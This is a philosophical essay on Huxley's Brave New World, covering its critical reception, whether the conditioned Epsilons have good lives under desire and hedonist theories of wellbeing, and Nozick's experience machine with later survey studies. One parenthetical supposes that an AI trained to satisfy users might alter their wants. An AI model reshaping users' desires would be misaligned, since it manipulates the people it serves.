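Huxley was right about some of these goods. A famous view, for example, is less enjoyable when people have to queue to see it. But his argument is about how much happiness a mass society can produce, and it gives no reason to think that happiness would not be enough if people got it. The World State has also dealt with the problem in much the way he suggested, by using sleep-teaching to make Beta children glad that they don't belong to any other caste.

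### Contempt for vulgar pleasures

Farrell thinks much of the disgust in the novel is contempt for the pleasures of the masses. Huxley welcomed eugenics if it improved people, and he accepted central control as a necessary evil. On Farrell's reading, only the pandering to popular taste revolted him. In an essay on America, Huxley mocked undertakers for calling themselves "morticians". He complained that only in America had the "necessary millions", who do the world's work, believed they were the equals of the "unnecessary few", who produce its art and science.

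The novel provides plenty of evidence for this reading. Adults chant a nursery rhyme that begins "Orgy-porgy" while beating time on one another's buttocks. They play Electro-magnetic Golf, and their children play Centrifugal Bumble-puppy. Much of the effect comes from the names. In Bumble-puppy, a child throws a ball onto the top of a tower, and a spinning disc flings it out for the others to catch. With a plainer name, it would seem a harmless way to spend an afternoon. Scott Peller, in *Huxley's Brave New World* (2008), a collection edited by Izzo and Kirkpatrick, thinks Huxley means readers to deride Lenina for failing to see through her conditioning. Readers who are laughing at her will find it hard to judge how well her life is going.

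Farrell partly supports a more charitable reading. He grants that Huxley could be compassionate towards the working classes, despised the pretensions of the aristocracy, and saw the irony of wanting a harsh world for the sake of its great art. If Huxley had simply been a snob, one would expect John and Bernard, who love poetry and solitude, to come out of the novel better. Bradley Buchanan, in the same collection as Peller, argues that Huxley uses John to explore flaws in the humanity that critics assume he is celebrating. One can also share the humanist's wish that nobody should have to bury their talents, as Helmholtz does by writing jingles, without sneering at people who like the feelies.

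The novelist Rebecca West gave another charitable reading in the *Daily Telegraph* in February 1932. *Brave New World at 75* (Nicol, 2007) quotes her as saying that Huxley was attacking a modern spirit that leads people to spend all their energy on material arrangements and stop speculating about their existence and destiny. Even someone with exquisite taste who spent every evening at the opera would have this fault if she never wondered what she was doing with her life.

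Both readings fit parts of the book. But a reader who shares Huxley's distaste for popular amusements and one who shares West's concern may feel the same revulsion at the same page, so we can't tell from the revulsion alone which of them is right about why the World State is bad.

### The first reviews

English readers bought 13,000 copies of *Brave New World* within a year, so it beat Huxley's previous novel by 3,000. Most of the reviews were hostile, though Bloom (2011), in *Aldous Huxley's Brave New World*, exaggerates in calling them uniformly negative. Nicol quotes praise from the biochemist Joseph Needham, who thought the biology "perfectly right".

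Hostile reviewers objected more to the book than to the World State. Wells said that a writer of Huxley's standing had "no right to betray the future", and in a 1935 letter he still complained about the "bitter satire on progressive ideas". The *New Statesman* called the novel "a thin little joke". The *Times Literary Supplement* found the details of life in the World State dull and thought the large amount of sex didn't make up for it. The poet L. A. G. Strong compared Huxley to a man standing beside a dunghill, shuddering and holding his nose.

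Other critics thought Huxley was worrying about the wrong thing. Granville Hicks, a Marxist, asked how anyone could worry about Utopia when there was war in Asia, bankruptcy in Europe and starvation everywhere. The economist Henry Hazlitt (1932), in *What's Wrong With Utopia?*, allowed that an ideal state might need a little suffering and irrationality, but remarked that the world had always had enough of both. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to add suffering to the world of 1932, but it doesn't settle whether the World State would be a good place, because a society can be bad even if nobody is likely to build it.

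Bertrand Russell came closest to asking why the World State disgusts readers. In a review called "We Don't Want to Be Happy", which Nicol quotes at length, he said that it would disgust every normal reader, though he had tried hard to believe that it would improve on the existing world. At moments he could think so, but he could never feel it. One explanation he gave was that people value happiness less than they suppose. Another was that they hate the idea of scientists moulding them. Russell called this hatred irrational, because natural causes shape every embryo and moral propaganda shapes every child. He concluded that we don't mind people moulding human beings as long as they do it badly.

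There is a good reason to prefer bad moulding, though. A child whose parents preach at her without much success grows up able to disagree with them. Russell thought this kind of freedom was an illusion, but whatever caused the child's beliefs, she can change her mind when she hears an objection, while Lenina repeats a slogan. The feeling Russell dismissed may therefore be a sensible concern for autonomy. If so, it explains some of the disgust without our having to suppose that people care little about happiness.

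Russell claimed to speak for every normal reader, but he and the other reviewers were professional writers, and some of them knew Huxley or Wells. A dozen reviews can't show how common each reaction was. Finding out would require asking many ordinary readers, and preferably giving some of them a version of the story without the twins or the feelies.

### Orwell on rulers without a motive

In *Freedom and Happiness* (1946), George Orwell compared Huxley's novel with *We*, by the Russian writer Yevgeny Zamyatin. In *We*, a government called the Single State takes away people's freedom to make them happy, and executes rebels in public while official poets recite odes. Orwell preferred *We* because Zamyatin understood the cruelty and leader-worship of totalitarian states. He complained that Huxley's rulers have no hunger for power and no strong motive for staying at the top, and that there is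 no clear reason for the castes. He also found life in the World State so pointless that he could hardly believe such a society would last.

Mond would dispute the first complaint. He justifies the castes by citing the civil war in Cyprus, and says he governs out of a duty to make other people happy. Orwell's doubt that the society could last is more interesting, because he doesn't say who would mind the pointlessness. If the citizens do, they are not content, and the Controllers have failed in their aim. If they don't, their lives may still be pointless, but it is hard to see why that would bring the government down.

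### Adorno on happiness and culture

In "Aldous Huxley and Utopia," an essay in *Prisms*, the German philosopher Theodor Adorno argues that Huxley posed a false choice. As he reads the novel, people must choose between barbarous happiness and a higher culture that makes them unhappy. Adorno denies that the two exclude each other. Romeo and Juliet's love is supposed to be finer than anything in the World State, but they long to be in bed together, and their poetry about the nightingale and the lark expresses that longing. Someone who admired the poetry but despised the physical satisfaction would misunderstand the poetry.

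Adorno also accuses Huxley of making a cult of suffering. John's remark to Mond that people need something "with tears for a change" reminds Adorno of Christianity, which promises salvation through suffering. Huxley's novel offers no salvation, so the suffering becomes an absurd end in itself. Adorno adds that "live dangerously", a phrase of Nietzsche's that John echoes, made a perfect slogan for Mussolini. The criticism is fairer to John than to Huxley, who shows John's taste for suffering leading him to whip himself and finally hang himself.

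Adorno agrees with Huxley that the happiness of the World State's citizens is bad, because the state has implanted the wants that it satisfies. But he thinks Huxley judges this happiness worthless by the standards of traditional culture and then concludes that happiness as such is worthless. Adorno would judge the citizens' happiness by its own standards. After John objects to a feely, Lenina wonders why he had to go out of his way to spoil things. Adorno takes her irritation as a sign that she suspects something is wrong with her kind of happiness.

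If Adorno is right about Lenina, a hedonist could agree that her life is going badly. But he may be reading too much into her remark. People who thoroughly enjoyed a film also get annoyed when a companion sneers at it. Adorno also admits that nobody can currently tell true needs from false ones, which makes it hard for him to say that Lenina's are false.

Like Hicks, Adorno thought it pointless to worry about what would become of people once hunger and distress had disappeared. He quotes his colleague Max Horkheimer, who objected to mass culture because it reconciled people to getting too little, not because it gave them too much or made their lives too secure. Neither man's complaint would apply to a society that gave people plenty of what they really needed.

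### Ugliness, twins and bad taste

Huxley meant Lenina's brisk promiscuity to put readers off, but Adorno found her highly seductive and thought the World State would lose its horror if she represented all of it. Much of the horror is in Huxley's descriptions of the lower castes. When John visits a factory, he sees eighty-three almost noseless Deltas at one set of machines and fifty-six ginger Gammas at another, and he goes outside to be sick. Later, he thinks of maggots when he sees a crowd of identical Deltas coming for their soma.

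If the Hatchery made ninety-six handsome, clever copies of Helmholtz instead, a visitor might find them eerie but probably wouldn't vomit. Each copy's life could be as good as Helmholtz's, and ordinary identical twins don't seem any worse off for looking alike. Stunting the Deltas does injure them, but John's nausea comes from how they look and how many of them there are. A crowd of healthy, identical people might have upset him too.

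Bad taste is harder to dismiss. The Controllers could have replaced "Orgy-porgy" with Monteverdi and the feelies with *Othello*, and used recordings to make sleeping children love both. Readers who found that World State much less repellent would learn that they had been reacting largely to the entertainment. Someone with refined tastes might also hate a seaside town in a free country where people spend their holidays on slot machines and karaoke, without thinking that anybody there had been wronged or was even having a bad holiday. Mill would say that the holidaymakers were missing better pleasures. He might be right, but he would need his test of competent judges to show it, because distaste for karaoke isn't enough.

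Contentment is also at a disadvantage in fiction. In 1962, after writing a utopia he approved of, Huxley said that it is fairly easy to write a good book about misfortune and madness, and exceedingly hard to be interesting about happiness. Mond similarly says that real happiness looks squalid beside the compensations people find for misery. Most people would be glad to have a quiet, pleasant fortnight, even though it would make a poor novel.

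## The Epsilons, who are made to want little

The Epsilons do the World State's most menial work, and Huxley shows only one of them up close, a small liftman in a black tunic. In chapter 4, he takes Lenina and a crowd of Alphas up to the roof. When he opens the gates and the sun comes in, he says "Oh, roof!" in a voice of rapture. The passengers walk off, a loudspeaker orders him down to the eighteenth floor, and he sinks back into his usual stupor.

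The liftman obviously prefers the roof to the lift shaft, but he gets only a few seconds of it at a time. A hedonist could object to that and propose giving him a job outdoors. Suppose, then, that an Epsilon sweeps the roof all day. He enjoys sweeping, has soma and games in the evening, and never wants anything he can't get. Mond asks what more the lower castes could ask for, and this Epsilon couldn't tell him. He might still be badly off without knowing it, or he might have a good life and still have a grievance against the people who made him.

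An Epsilon starts as an egg of what the Director of the Hatchery calls Epsilon heredity. When the embryo has been in its bottle for about forty days, a mechanic slows the pump that supplies its oxygen. According to the novel's first chapter, the shortage damages the brain first and then the skeleton. Embryos on seventy per cent of the normal oxygen become dwarfs, and those on less become eyeless monsters, whom Henry Foster dismisses as "no use at all". After the child leaves the bottle, nurseries train him to enjoy his future work. The Director says that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

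Shmoop, an online study guide, quotes Mond's remark that an Epsilon's sacrifices "aren't sacrifices", because his conditioning has laid down rails for him to run along. The guide calls this the worst kind of imprisonment, since Epsilons can't understand that they are prisoners. But prison is bad in large part because prisoners want to be somewhere else, and Epsilons don't. If Epsilons are badly off, it must be for some other reason.

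Asking an Epsilon whether his life is good wouldn't help us find out. In chapter 5, Lenina supposes that Epsilons don't mind being Epsilons, and remembers the lesson "Even Epsilons are useful," which SparkNotes explains she first heard at night as a small girl. Henry tells her that if she were an Epsilon, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta. He is right, so an Epsilon's gratitude is no evidence that his life is good or bad.

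### Ten wants, four of them met

The sweeper gets everything he wants, so desire theorists seem to have to say that his life goes as well as possible for him. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires, four of which are satisfied. We could help her by satisfying the other six, or by removing them, perhaps with a drug, so that she has everything she wants.

| | Wants met | Wants unmet | Share met | Met minus unmet |
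|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 40% | −2 |
| Somebody removes the six unmet wants | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Somebody then adds six wants that the world already satisfies | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Somebody satisfies the original six instead | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

A desire theorist who counts only satisfied wants can say that the drug did not make her better off, since she had four satisfied wants before and has four now. But this reply stops helping once we give her six new wants that are easy to satisfy, because she then scores the same on every count as if she had got the six things she originally wanted.

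Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, takes these two steps to their limit with a "preference adjustment machine". It deletes every unsatisfied want and creates the strongest possible wants for whatever happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user passionately wants it to be even. Zinke's target is the moral theory that we should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, which seems to imply that we should all plug one another in. (Anyone who trains an AI system to satisfy its users has a similar worry, that it may work on the users' wants.)

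Most people also want others to leave their wants alone, but Zinke points out that the machine can change that want first. A better safeguard is a rule that we should satisfy the wants people actually have, and change them only if we can't. Zinke doubts that anyone who cares only about the amount of satisfaction can justify this rule. The rule wouldn't protect an Epsilon anyway, because a forty-day-old embryo has no wants to satisfy.

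*The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of wellbeing, describes a machine that uses minor brain surgery to make someone want everything that actually happens, and asks whether this would be good for her. She is no longer frustrated, but she becomes lethargic because she never wants anything to be different. Desire theorists can reject Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like, because it leaves them without most of the things they wanted. They can't reject the desire machine for the same reason, since its users do get what they want.

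If we judge the surgery by the wants the patient had beforehand, almost any change of wants looks like a mistake, even an adult's loss of a childhood wish to be an astronaut. The surgery is a great success if we judge it by the wants she has afterwards. We could instead allow only changes that make her wants more coherent or follow naturally from the ones she has. That rule keeps her out of the machine, but it doesn't show that her life would go worse inside. It also rules out much of ordinary growing up, since few adults' wants are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five.

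*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that wants, like fears, can fit their objects well or badly. Fear fits things that can harm us, and wanting fits things that are worth wanting. On this view, the better a want fits, the more its satisfaction adds to a person's wellbeing. To use invented numbers, a sweeper with ten satisfied wants weighted at 0.2 each scores 2, while someone with four weighted at 0.9 each scores 3.6. The patient who comes to want every injustice in the world gains very little when that want is satisfied.

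This works well for the patient, but I doubt it works for the Epsilon, because the paper allows that what is worth wanting can vary between individuals. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner. An admirer of the World State could say that it is fitting for an Epsilon to want a broom. The Hatchery would then have changed the standard as well as the wants, and the sweeper would again get the highest possible rating. To avoid this, we would have to judge his wants by what is worth wanting for people in general, or for the person he would have become with enough oxygen. That is close to saying that some things are good for him whether he wants them or not.

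### Wants that were never otherwise

Philosophers and economists often discuss real people who want little in terms of adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk or changed to fit what a person can get. The best-known study is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thought such preferences were usually not autonomous, because circumstances had produced them without the person choosing them. He made an exception for people who deliberately change what they want, as the Stoics recommended.

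Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more worried about what people go without. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, even though Indian society generally treated widows much worse. A government that relied on complaints would have sent its doctors to the widowers. Nussbaum similarly argued that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, since women who have never had enough food or schooling may not ask for more.

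Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks these criticisms treat several different things as one. Some people still want something but have decided that wanting it is wrong. Some have learned that nothing they do makes any difference, and have given up without becoming happy. Some persuade themselves that the thing is worthless, like the fox with the grapes, and others train themselves to think only of its defects. Breakey defends a fifth group, who stop wanting something because the want was making them miserable. Even Nussbaum agrees that people are better off having given up the childhood wish to fly.

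An Epsilon doesn't belong to any of these five groups, because the people in them all start out wanting something they can't have, as the fox wanted the grapes. Elster's complaint that the world has distorted a person's wants assumes that the person once wanted something else, and the sweeper never did.

Does it matter that he has lost nothing he ever wanted? The American philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would erase his love for his spouse, family, philosophy and mountain biking, and replace it with tastes that were easier to satisfy. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking the pill against his wishes could be worse for him, however satisfied he would be later. The essay's preferred view is that we have reason to satisfy people's wants but no reason to create satisfied wants for their own sake. This explains what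 is wrong with the third row of the table, where somebody adds six easy wants and counts satisfying them as an improvement.

On the same view, the Hatchery deserves no credit for the sweeper's easy contentment. But it is also hard to blame the Hatchery for anything, at least where his wants are concerned. The essay does mention wants that people "would otherwise have had", and with enough oxygen he would have had plenty. Those wants never exist, though, so nobody suffers their frustration, and on some versions of the view they don't count.

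The sweeper has lost an ability. In his essay "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented baby. His carers can satisfy all his remaining wants. Nagel thought this was a severe misfortune for the man, even though we don't pity babies for having the minds of babies. Like a baby, the sweeper has never had a more capable mind. But babies normally develop one, and he would have too if a mechanic had not adjusted a pump.

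Breakey suggests that we might learn what people need by finding out what they can't adapt to. People who have no control over their lives tend to become resigned rather than content, so perhaps everyone needs some control. This is a sensible way to study human beings as they are, but it would be no use for judging the Hatchery, because the Hatchery made the Epsilons to adapt very well to their lives.

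### Whether satisfaction has to be one's own

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), the Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner looked for what was worth saving in hedonism, including the idea that someone's life goes well if he finds it agreeable or satisfying. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he required this satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. A person's report of being satisfied would normally settle whether his life was going well, but not if he was ignorant of something important to him or if indoctrination had given him his standards. An Epsilon is both ignorant and indoctrinated, so by Sumner's standard his saying he is satisfied would not settle the matter.

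We can think of the requirement as a discount. *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism* (Berkovski 2012) discusses such a rule for pleasures that depend on a false belief. A pleasure of strength *i* adds *i* to someone's wellbeing if what he is pleased about is real, but only *i* × *n* if it isn't, where *n* is a fraction well below one. Suppose we apply the same rule to satisfaction that comes from conditioning, and set *n* at 0.2. A sweeper whose satisfaction measures 10 then has a wellbeing of 2, although he feels no less satisfied.

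Berkovski objects that modifications like Sumner's make hedonism indistinguishable from its opposite, and that Sumner's theory lacks unity. If two people feel equally satisfied and one of them is better off, then something besides satisfaction matters. Sumner could agree and say that autonomy matters only because it multiplies the value of satisfaction. A free but miserable person would then gain nothing from autonomy, because there is no satisfaction to multiply. This position is coherent, and it illustrates why the value of a life might not be a sum of separate parts.

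I find another problem with the discount harder to answer. The Hatchery makes embryos bound for the tropics dread cold by moving them between warm tunnels and cool ones, and exposing them to hard X-rays in the cool ones. If one of these workers spent a night in a cold room, his misery would come entirely from conditioning, yet nobody would multiply it by 0.2. It seems odd to count his suffering in the cold in full but only a fifth of his pleasure in the warmth.

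Greg Bognar makes a different criticism in "Authentic Happiness" (2010). He argues that the way Sumner spells out his conditions leaves the theory extremely subjective, because a person's own priorities determine how much a piece of information matters to her wellbeing. Suppose somebody explains to our sweeper that he was deprived of oxygen as an embryo, and he goes back to sweeping. By his own priorities, the information didn't matter. If we reply that it should have mattered to him, we are applying a standard that isn't his, which Sumner wanted to avoid.

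Dale Dorsey rejects the whole approach. In "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), he argues that a preference isn't suspect just because it is adaptive, and that if something is wrong with it, the reason is something else. This seems right for ordinary cases. A woman who moves from London to the Highlands may stop caring about opera and start caring about hillwalking only because the Highlands have hills and no opera, but her walks still do her as much good as anyone else's.

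Dorsey's view looks even better if we change how the sweeper came to be as he is. Some people suffer brain damage from lack of oxygen during birth, and grow up with simple wants and a good deal of enjoyment. Telling such a man that his enjoyment counts for less because of how it came about would be insulting and implausible. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, has warned that talk of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. Readers who are sure that the sweeper's contentment is worthless can test that view by asking whether they would say the same to this man.

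Now suppose that the midwife deliberately caused the lack of oxygen because the hospital needed cleaners. Nearly everyone, including hedonists, will agree that she had no right to do it and that the man's cheerfulness doesn't make the wrong any less terrible. People will disagree about whether she made him worse off. If he enjoys his life as much as he would have otherwise, a hedonist has to say that she didn't, which sounds false to many people. Hooker's sympathy test treats pity as a sign that we think someone's life goes worse. Most of us would pity the man as well as being angry with the midwife, which suggests that we think she made his life worse.

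I think this is better evidence against hedonism than readers' reactions to the novel, but it isn't conclusive. Real brain damage usually brings pain, dependence and other people's unkindness, and our pity may be a response to those. The World State spares Epsilons most of these by arranging society so that nobody expects them to do anything difficult.

### Upbringing and conditioning

In *Preference adaptation and human enhancement*, Schermer (2013) says that one could, in a sense, call what the World State does to its people enhancement, since they are all very content, but that they lose self-determination and autonomy in exchange for this happiness. Some philosophers define enhancement by its effect on wellbeing, an approach that Hirsch traces to Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane. By that definition, if wellbeing were only happiness, depriving an embryo of oxygen could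 count as enhancement.

Schermer's word "lose" needs care, though, because no baby is autonomous. Parents choose a child's language, food, songs and often religion without the child's consent. Bertrand Russell emphasised this when he reviewed the novel, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner later used a similar point to defend deliberately shaping people's behaviour. If everybody's wants come from other people, we need to know what the nurseries do that ordinary parents don't.

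Parenting differs from the World State's conditioning because a child who is taught not to bite will be able to assess the reasons at fifteen. The Controllers also have a reason for wanting sweepers, but they make sure that the sweeper will never be able to assess it. People usually say the difference is that parents give reasons, but toddlers learn to stop biting long before they can follow an argument about other people's pain, and "because I said so" contains no more reasoning than the World State's recordings.

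A related answer is that a well-brought-up person can change her mind. Breakey describes a woman called Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly, hoping to make money from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and still loves the game. Breakey says that stopping her from playing would do her real harm, however she came to want it. To explain why, we can use a test suggested by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, in which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Amy's endorsement carries weight because she has seen what her parents did and has other things she could do instead.

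Bruckner's test gives either no answer or the wrong one for the sweeper. He may not be able to examine his preferences at all. If he can, he will do it with a mind trained in the nurseries to approve, and he will probably endorse sweeping wholeheartedly. A person can revise what he wants only if he has the mental capacity to do so.

That suggests looking at what an upbringing does to a child's capacities. No upbringing can develop all of them, since a child who practises the violin for four hours a day has less time for football. Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should keep a child's important options available until she can choose among them. One of his examples was the Amish, a religious community in the United States. In 1972, the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade,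 at about fourteen. Leaving school that early closes some careers and makes others hard to enter. But Amish teenagers can still read, argue and leave the community, and some do leave.

Another answer is that parents act for the child's sake. Zinke gives the example of Ann, a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star. Her parents might encourage her interest in painting and hope that she forgets about singing, which manipulates her a little, but for her own good. But the Hatchery stunts embryos exactly as much as is useful to the state. It stops at dwarfs because eyeless monsters can't work, and when a researcher in Mombasa produced people who were full-grown at six and a half, the objection was that they were too stupid even for Epsilon jobs. Even if the civil war in Cyprus proved the need for Epsilons, as Mond would say, the benefit goes to everyone else.

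| | Reasons the child can assess later | Room to revise | Capacities intact | Whose interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a toddler from biting | Yes | Yes | Yes | The child's and other people's |
| Steering Ann towards painting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ann's |
| Forcing Amy to practise | Yes, bad ones | Yes | Yes | Mainly her parents' |
| Ending school at fourteen | Yes | Yes, at some cost | Partly | The child's, in the parents' view |
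| Sleep-teaching a Beta | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Mainly the state's |
| Making an Epsilon | No | No | No | The state's |

Since the Epsilon does badly on all of these things, we can't tell from his case which matters most. We can learn more by changing one at a time. Suppose two loving parents have read that simple people are happier, and for their daughter's sake they have a doctor reduce her oxygen before birth. They are right that she will be happier, and they gain nothing themselves. I expect most people would still be appalled, so good intentions aren't enough. Amy's parents had bad intentions and treated her badly, but they left her abilities alone, and she was able to recover.

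Capacities therefore seem to matter more than motives, and the other two answers depend on them as well. A child with an undamaged mind can eventually ask for reasons and change her mind about the answers. A hedonist could reply that these abilities are valuable only because they usually help people be happy, and that the loving parents appall us because we can't believe they were right about the child's happiness. I can't rule that out, because it is hard to imagine knowing such a thing about a child before birth.

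### "He would not otherwise have existed"

A defender of the World State can also say that the sweeper has nothing to complain about, because he enjoys his life and wouldn't exist without the demand for Epsilons. The Hatchery makes embryos to order. If the state had wanted an Alpha, it would have used a different egg and made somebody else, so the sweeper could never have been an Alpha himself.

Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is a serious problem when an act determines who will exist, but the mechanic's act doesn't. By the fortieth day the embryo is already in its bottle, and if he hadn't slowed the pump, the same embryo would have kept its oxygen and grown a better brain. Thousands of people have shortened limbs because their mothers took thalidomide early in pregnancy, and nobody denies that they have a complaint just because the drug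 acted on an embryo.

The defender may answer that the mothers who took thalidomide would have had their children anyway, whereas the state would never have made this embryo unless it meant to stunt it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to conceive a child and sell him into slavery. They wouldn't have had him otherwise, and his life may be worth living. But once he is born they can refuse to hand him over, and their reason for having him doesn't entitle them to go ahead. Likewise, the mechanic could leave the pump alone, and the Predestinators' plan for the embryo doesn't entitle him to stunt it.

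The reply works better for heredity. Choosing an egg that will produce a simple, placid person doesn't damage anyone, because no other life was available to the person who grows from it. We could imagine a Hatchery that made its sweepers only by choosing eggs, gave every embryo all the oxygen it needed, and taught the children as much as they could learn. An objective list theorist could still say that a sweeper's life contained less knowledge and achievement than most, but not that the Hatchery had made the sweeper worse off. He would have to object that it made a sweeper instead of someone more capable, or that it made people for jobs Lenina is glad she doesn't do.

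## The experience machine and the happiness pill

Suppose an adult with an undamaged mind chose engineered contentment for himself. Nobody would have stunted or conditioned him, so he would have no grievance against anyone. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that would make this choice possible, and thought we would choose not to use it.

The user of the experience machine floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate it so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel, making a friend or doing anything else she wants. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While she is inside, she doesn't know that none of it is happening. Others can plug in too, so she doesn't have to stay out to look after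 them. In a 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, she plugs in for life, and she can order a random element so that things still surprise her.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made and shuts out contact with anything deeper. Nozick then imagines better machines. A transformation machine would turn us into whoever we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever we would have produced ourselves. He still finds them disturbing, because they live our lives for us.

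### Lenina is not in a tank

Nozick's machine lacks nearly every feature of the World State that might explain why readers recoil from it. It has no castes, stunted embryos or police, and its user agreed to enter after learning how it worked. She can have the experience of watching *Othello* every evening, or of writing it. But she gives up contact with the real world, which the World State's citizens keep. Lenina really injects embryos at the Hatchery, and a real man will die of sleeping sickness, perhaps because she forgot his injection. Fanny really is her friend. The Controllers have hidden a great deal from Lenina, including history and most books, but the people and things around her are real.

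So Nozick's first two reasons hardly apply to her, because she does things and is a definite sort of person, good-natured and rather conventional. His third reason fits her better. Mond locks up the Bible and stops scientists from publishing, so his citizens rarely meet anything the state has not arranged for them. In 1989 Nozick imagined something a little like this, with everyone floating in the same tank and sharing one illusion. He thought this might be less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable.

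In another way, people who plug into the machine are treated better than Mond's citizens. They once knew the truth and chose to forget it, whereas nobody ever offered Lenina the truth. A reader could therefore refuse to plug in and still think that Lenina has a good life, or agree to plug in and still be angry with Mond.

### From a refusal to a theory

Berkovski sets out the argument against hedonism as a chain of premises. Applied to the machine, it goes roughly like this:

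1. If hedonism is true, two lives that feel exactly the same go equally well.
2. A life in the machine can feel exactly like a good life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, the life in the machine goes just as well.
4. But the life outside goes better.
5. So hedonism is false.

People's refusals are supposed to support step 4. Silverstein (*In Defense of Happiness*, 2000) thinks they don't, because Nozick uses "matter" in two senses. Saying that something matters to us can mean that we care about it or that it is good for us. Someone can care whether it rains today without rain being part of her wellbeing. Silverstein accepts that we care about more than our experiences, but denies that anything about wellbeing follows.

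Nozick was aware of the difference. In 1989 he wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends reading the whole argument this way, as a claim about the best explanation. A majority can't make something valuable by wanting it, but if most people care about reality for its own sake, one good explanation is that it is worth caring about. Dan Weijers, a critic of the argument, has listed twenty-eight scholars who treated the machine as refuting hedonism.

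The explanation works only if people do refuse because they care about reality. Silverstein also suggests that they refuse because of pleasure, since pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the refusals look like a counterexample to the theory of motivation he relies on. A weaker version is more plausible. The thought of climbing into a tank may put people off a lifetime of bliss, just as people delay going to the dentist even when they know they will be better off for it.

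### Leaving a machine you are already in

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the choice by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, later tried this on students. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, from an article on De Brigard's 2010 paper, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, we would expect them to leave this one.

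De Brigard told one group of students that outside the machine they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third nothing about their real lives. Each group had 24 students, according to Weijers (2019) in *There's No Place Like Home*. Only three of the 24 students in the prison group chose reality. Students found life in Monaco about as attractive as a reality they knew nothing about. When he told a further group that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

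De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this account, people choose to stay wherever they already are, whether in the tank or out of it.

The prison result has had more influence than it deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent of people would leave a machine, without mentioning the prison. Nozick had ruled out comparisons with dire alternatives, and someone who values reality highly might still not want to spend it in jail. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so we can't tell how much of the difference between his results and other researchers' is due to the students. With only 24 people in a group, a figure near half could easily be off by twenty percentage points.

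The 59 per cent figure helps hedonists less than it seems to, because about two in five students would still have left everyone they had ever known for a life they knew only to be real and completely different. A hedonist could attribute this to curiosity, but the students would have been giving up a lot to satisfy it.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that wanting to keep one's friends and home isn't a bias. He put a similar question to people of different ages and backgrounds in two countries, stressing that leaving the machine would mean starting a new life in reality, and 71 per cent said they would stay. If Smith is right, both sets of answers make sense, because people want to keep the friends they have, even if those inside the machine have only what they have always taken for friends.

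Readers of *Brave New World* also compare a strange life with the one they are used to. Lenina does the same when she visits the Reservation, where the sight of an old man and of women breastfeeding appals her. Some of her horror comes from unfamiliarity, and some of ours at the feelies probably does too.

### Advice for Boris

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to write a version of the story without these distractions. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as that it might break down. Others said that coming out every two years would be depressing, or that they had responsibilities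 to other people.

Weijers's other scenarios included three that changed the story step by step. The middle two figures below come from subtracting the differences he reported.

| Scenario | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 84% |
| The reader still chooses for herself, with fewer distractions in the story | about 68% |
| The reader decides what a stranger called Boris should do | about 56% |
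| Boris has already spent half his time in a machine | about 45% |

In the last scenario, Boris had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine, and 55 per cent of the students thought he should go into it permanently. Only 77 people answered, so a different sample could easily have produced a majority against. Weijers concluded that his best version of the thought experiment gave no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

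In a survey he ran in 2011, Boris still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students, or 60 per cent, thought he should connect. In 2012 Boris only felt as if he was making decisions, and 55 per cent thought he should connect. If autonomy had mattered greatly to these students, the drop would probably have been bigger. But the two surveys used different students, and some may have overlooked the changed sentence.

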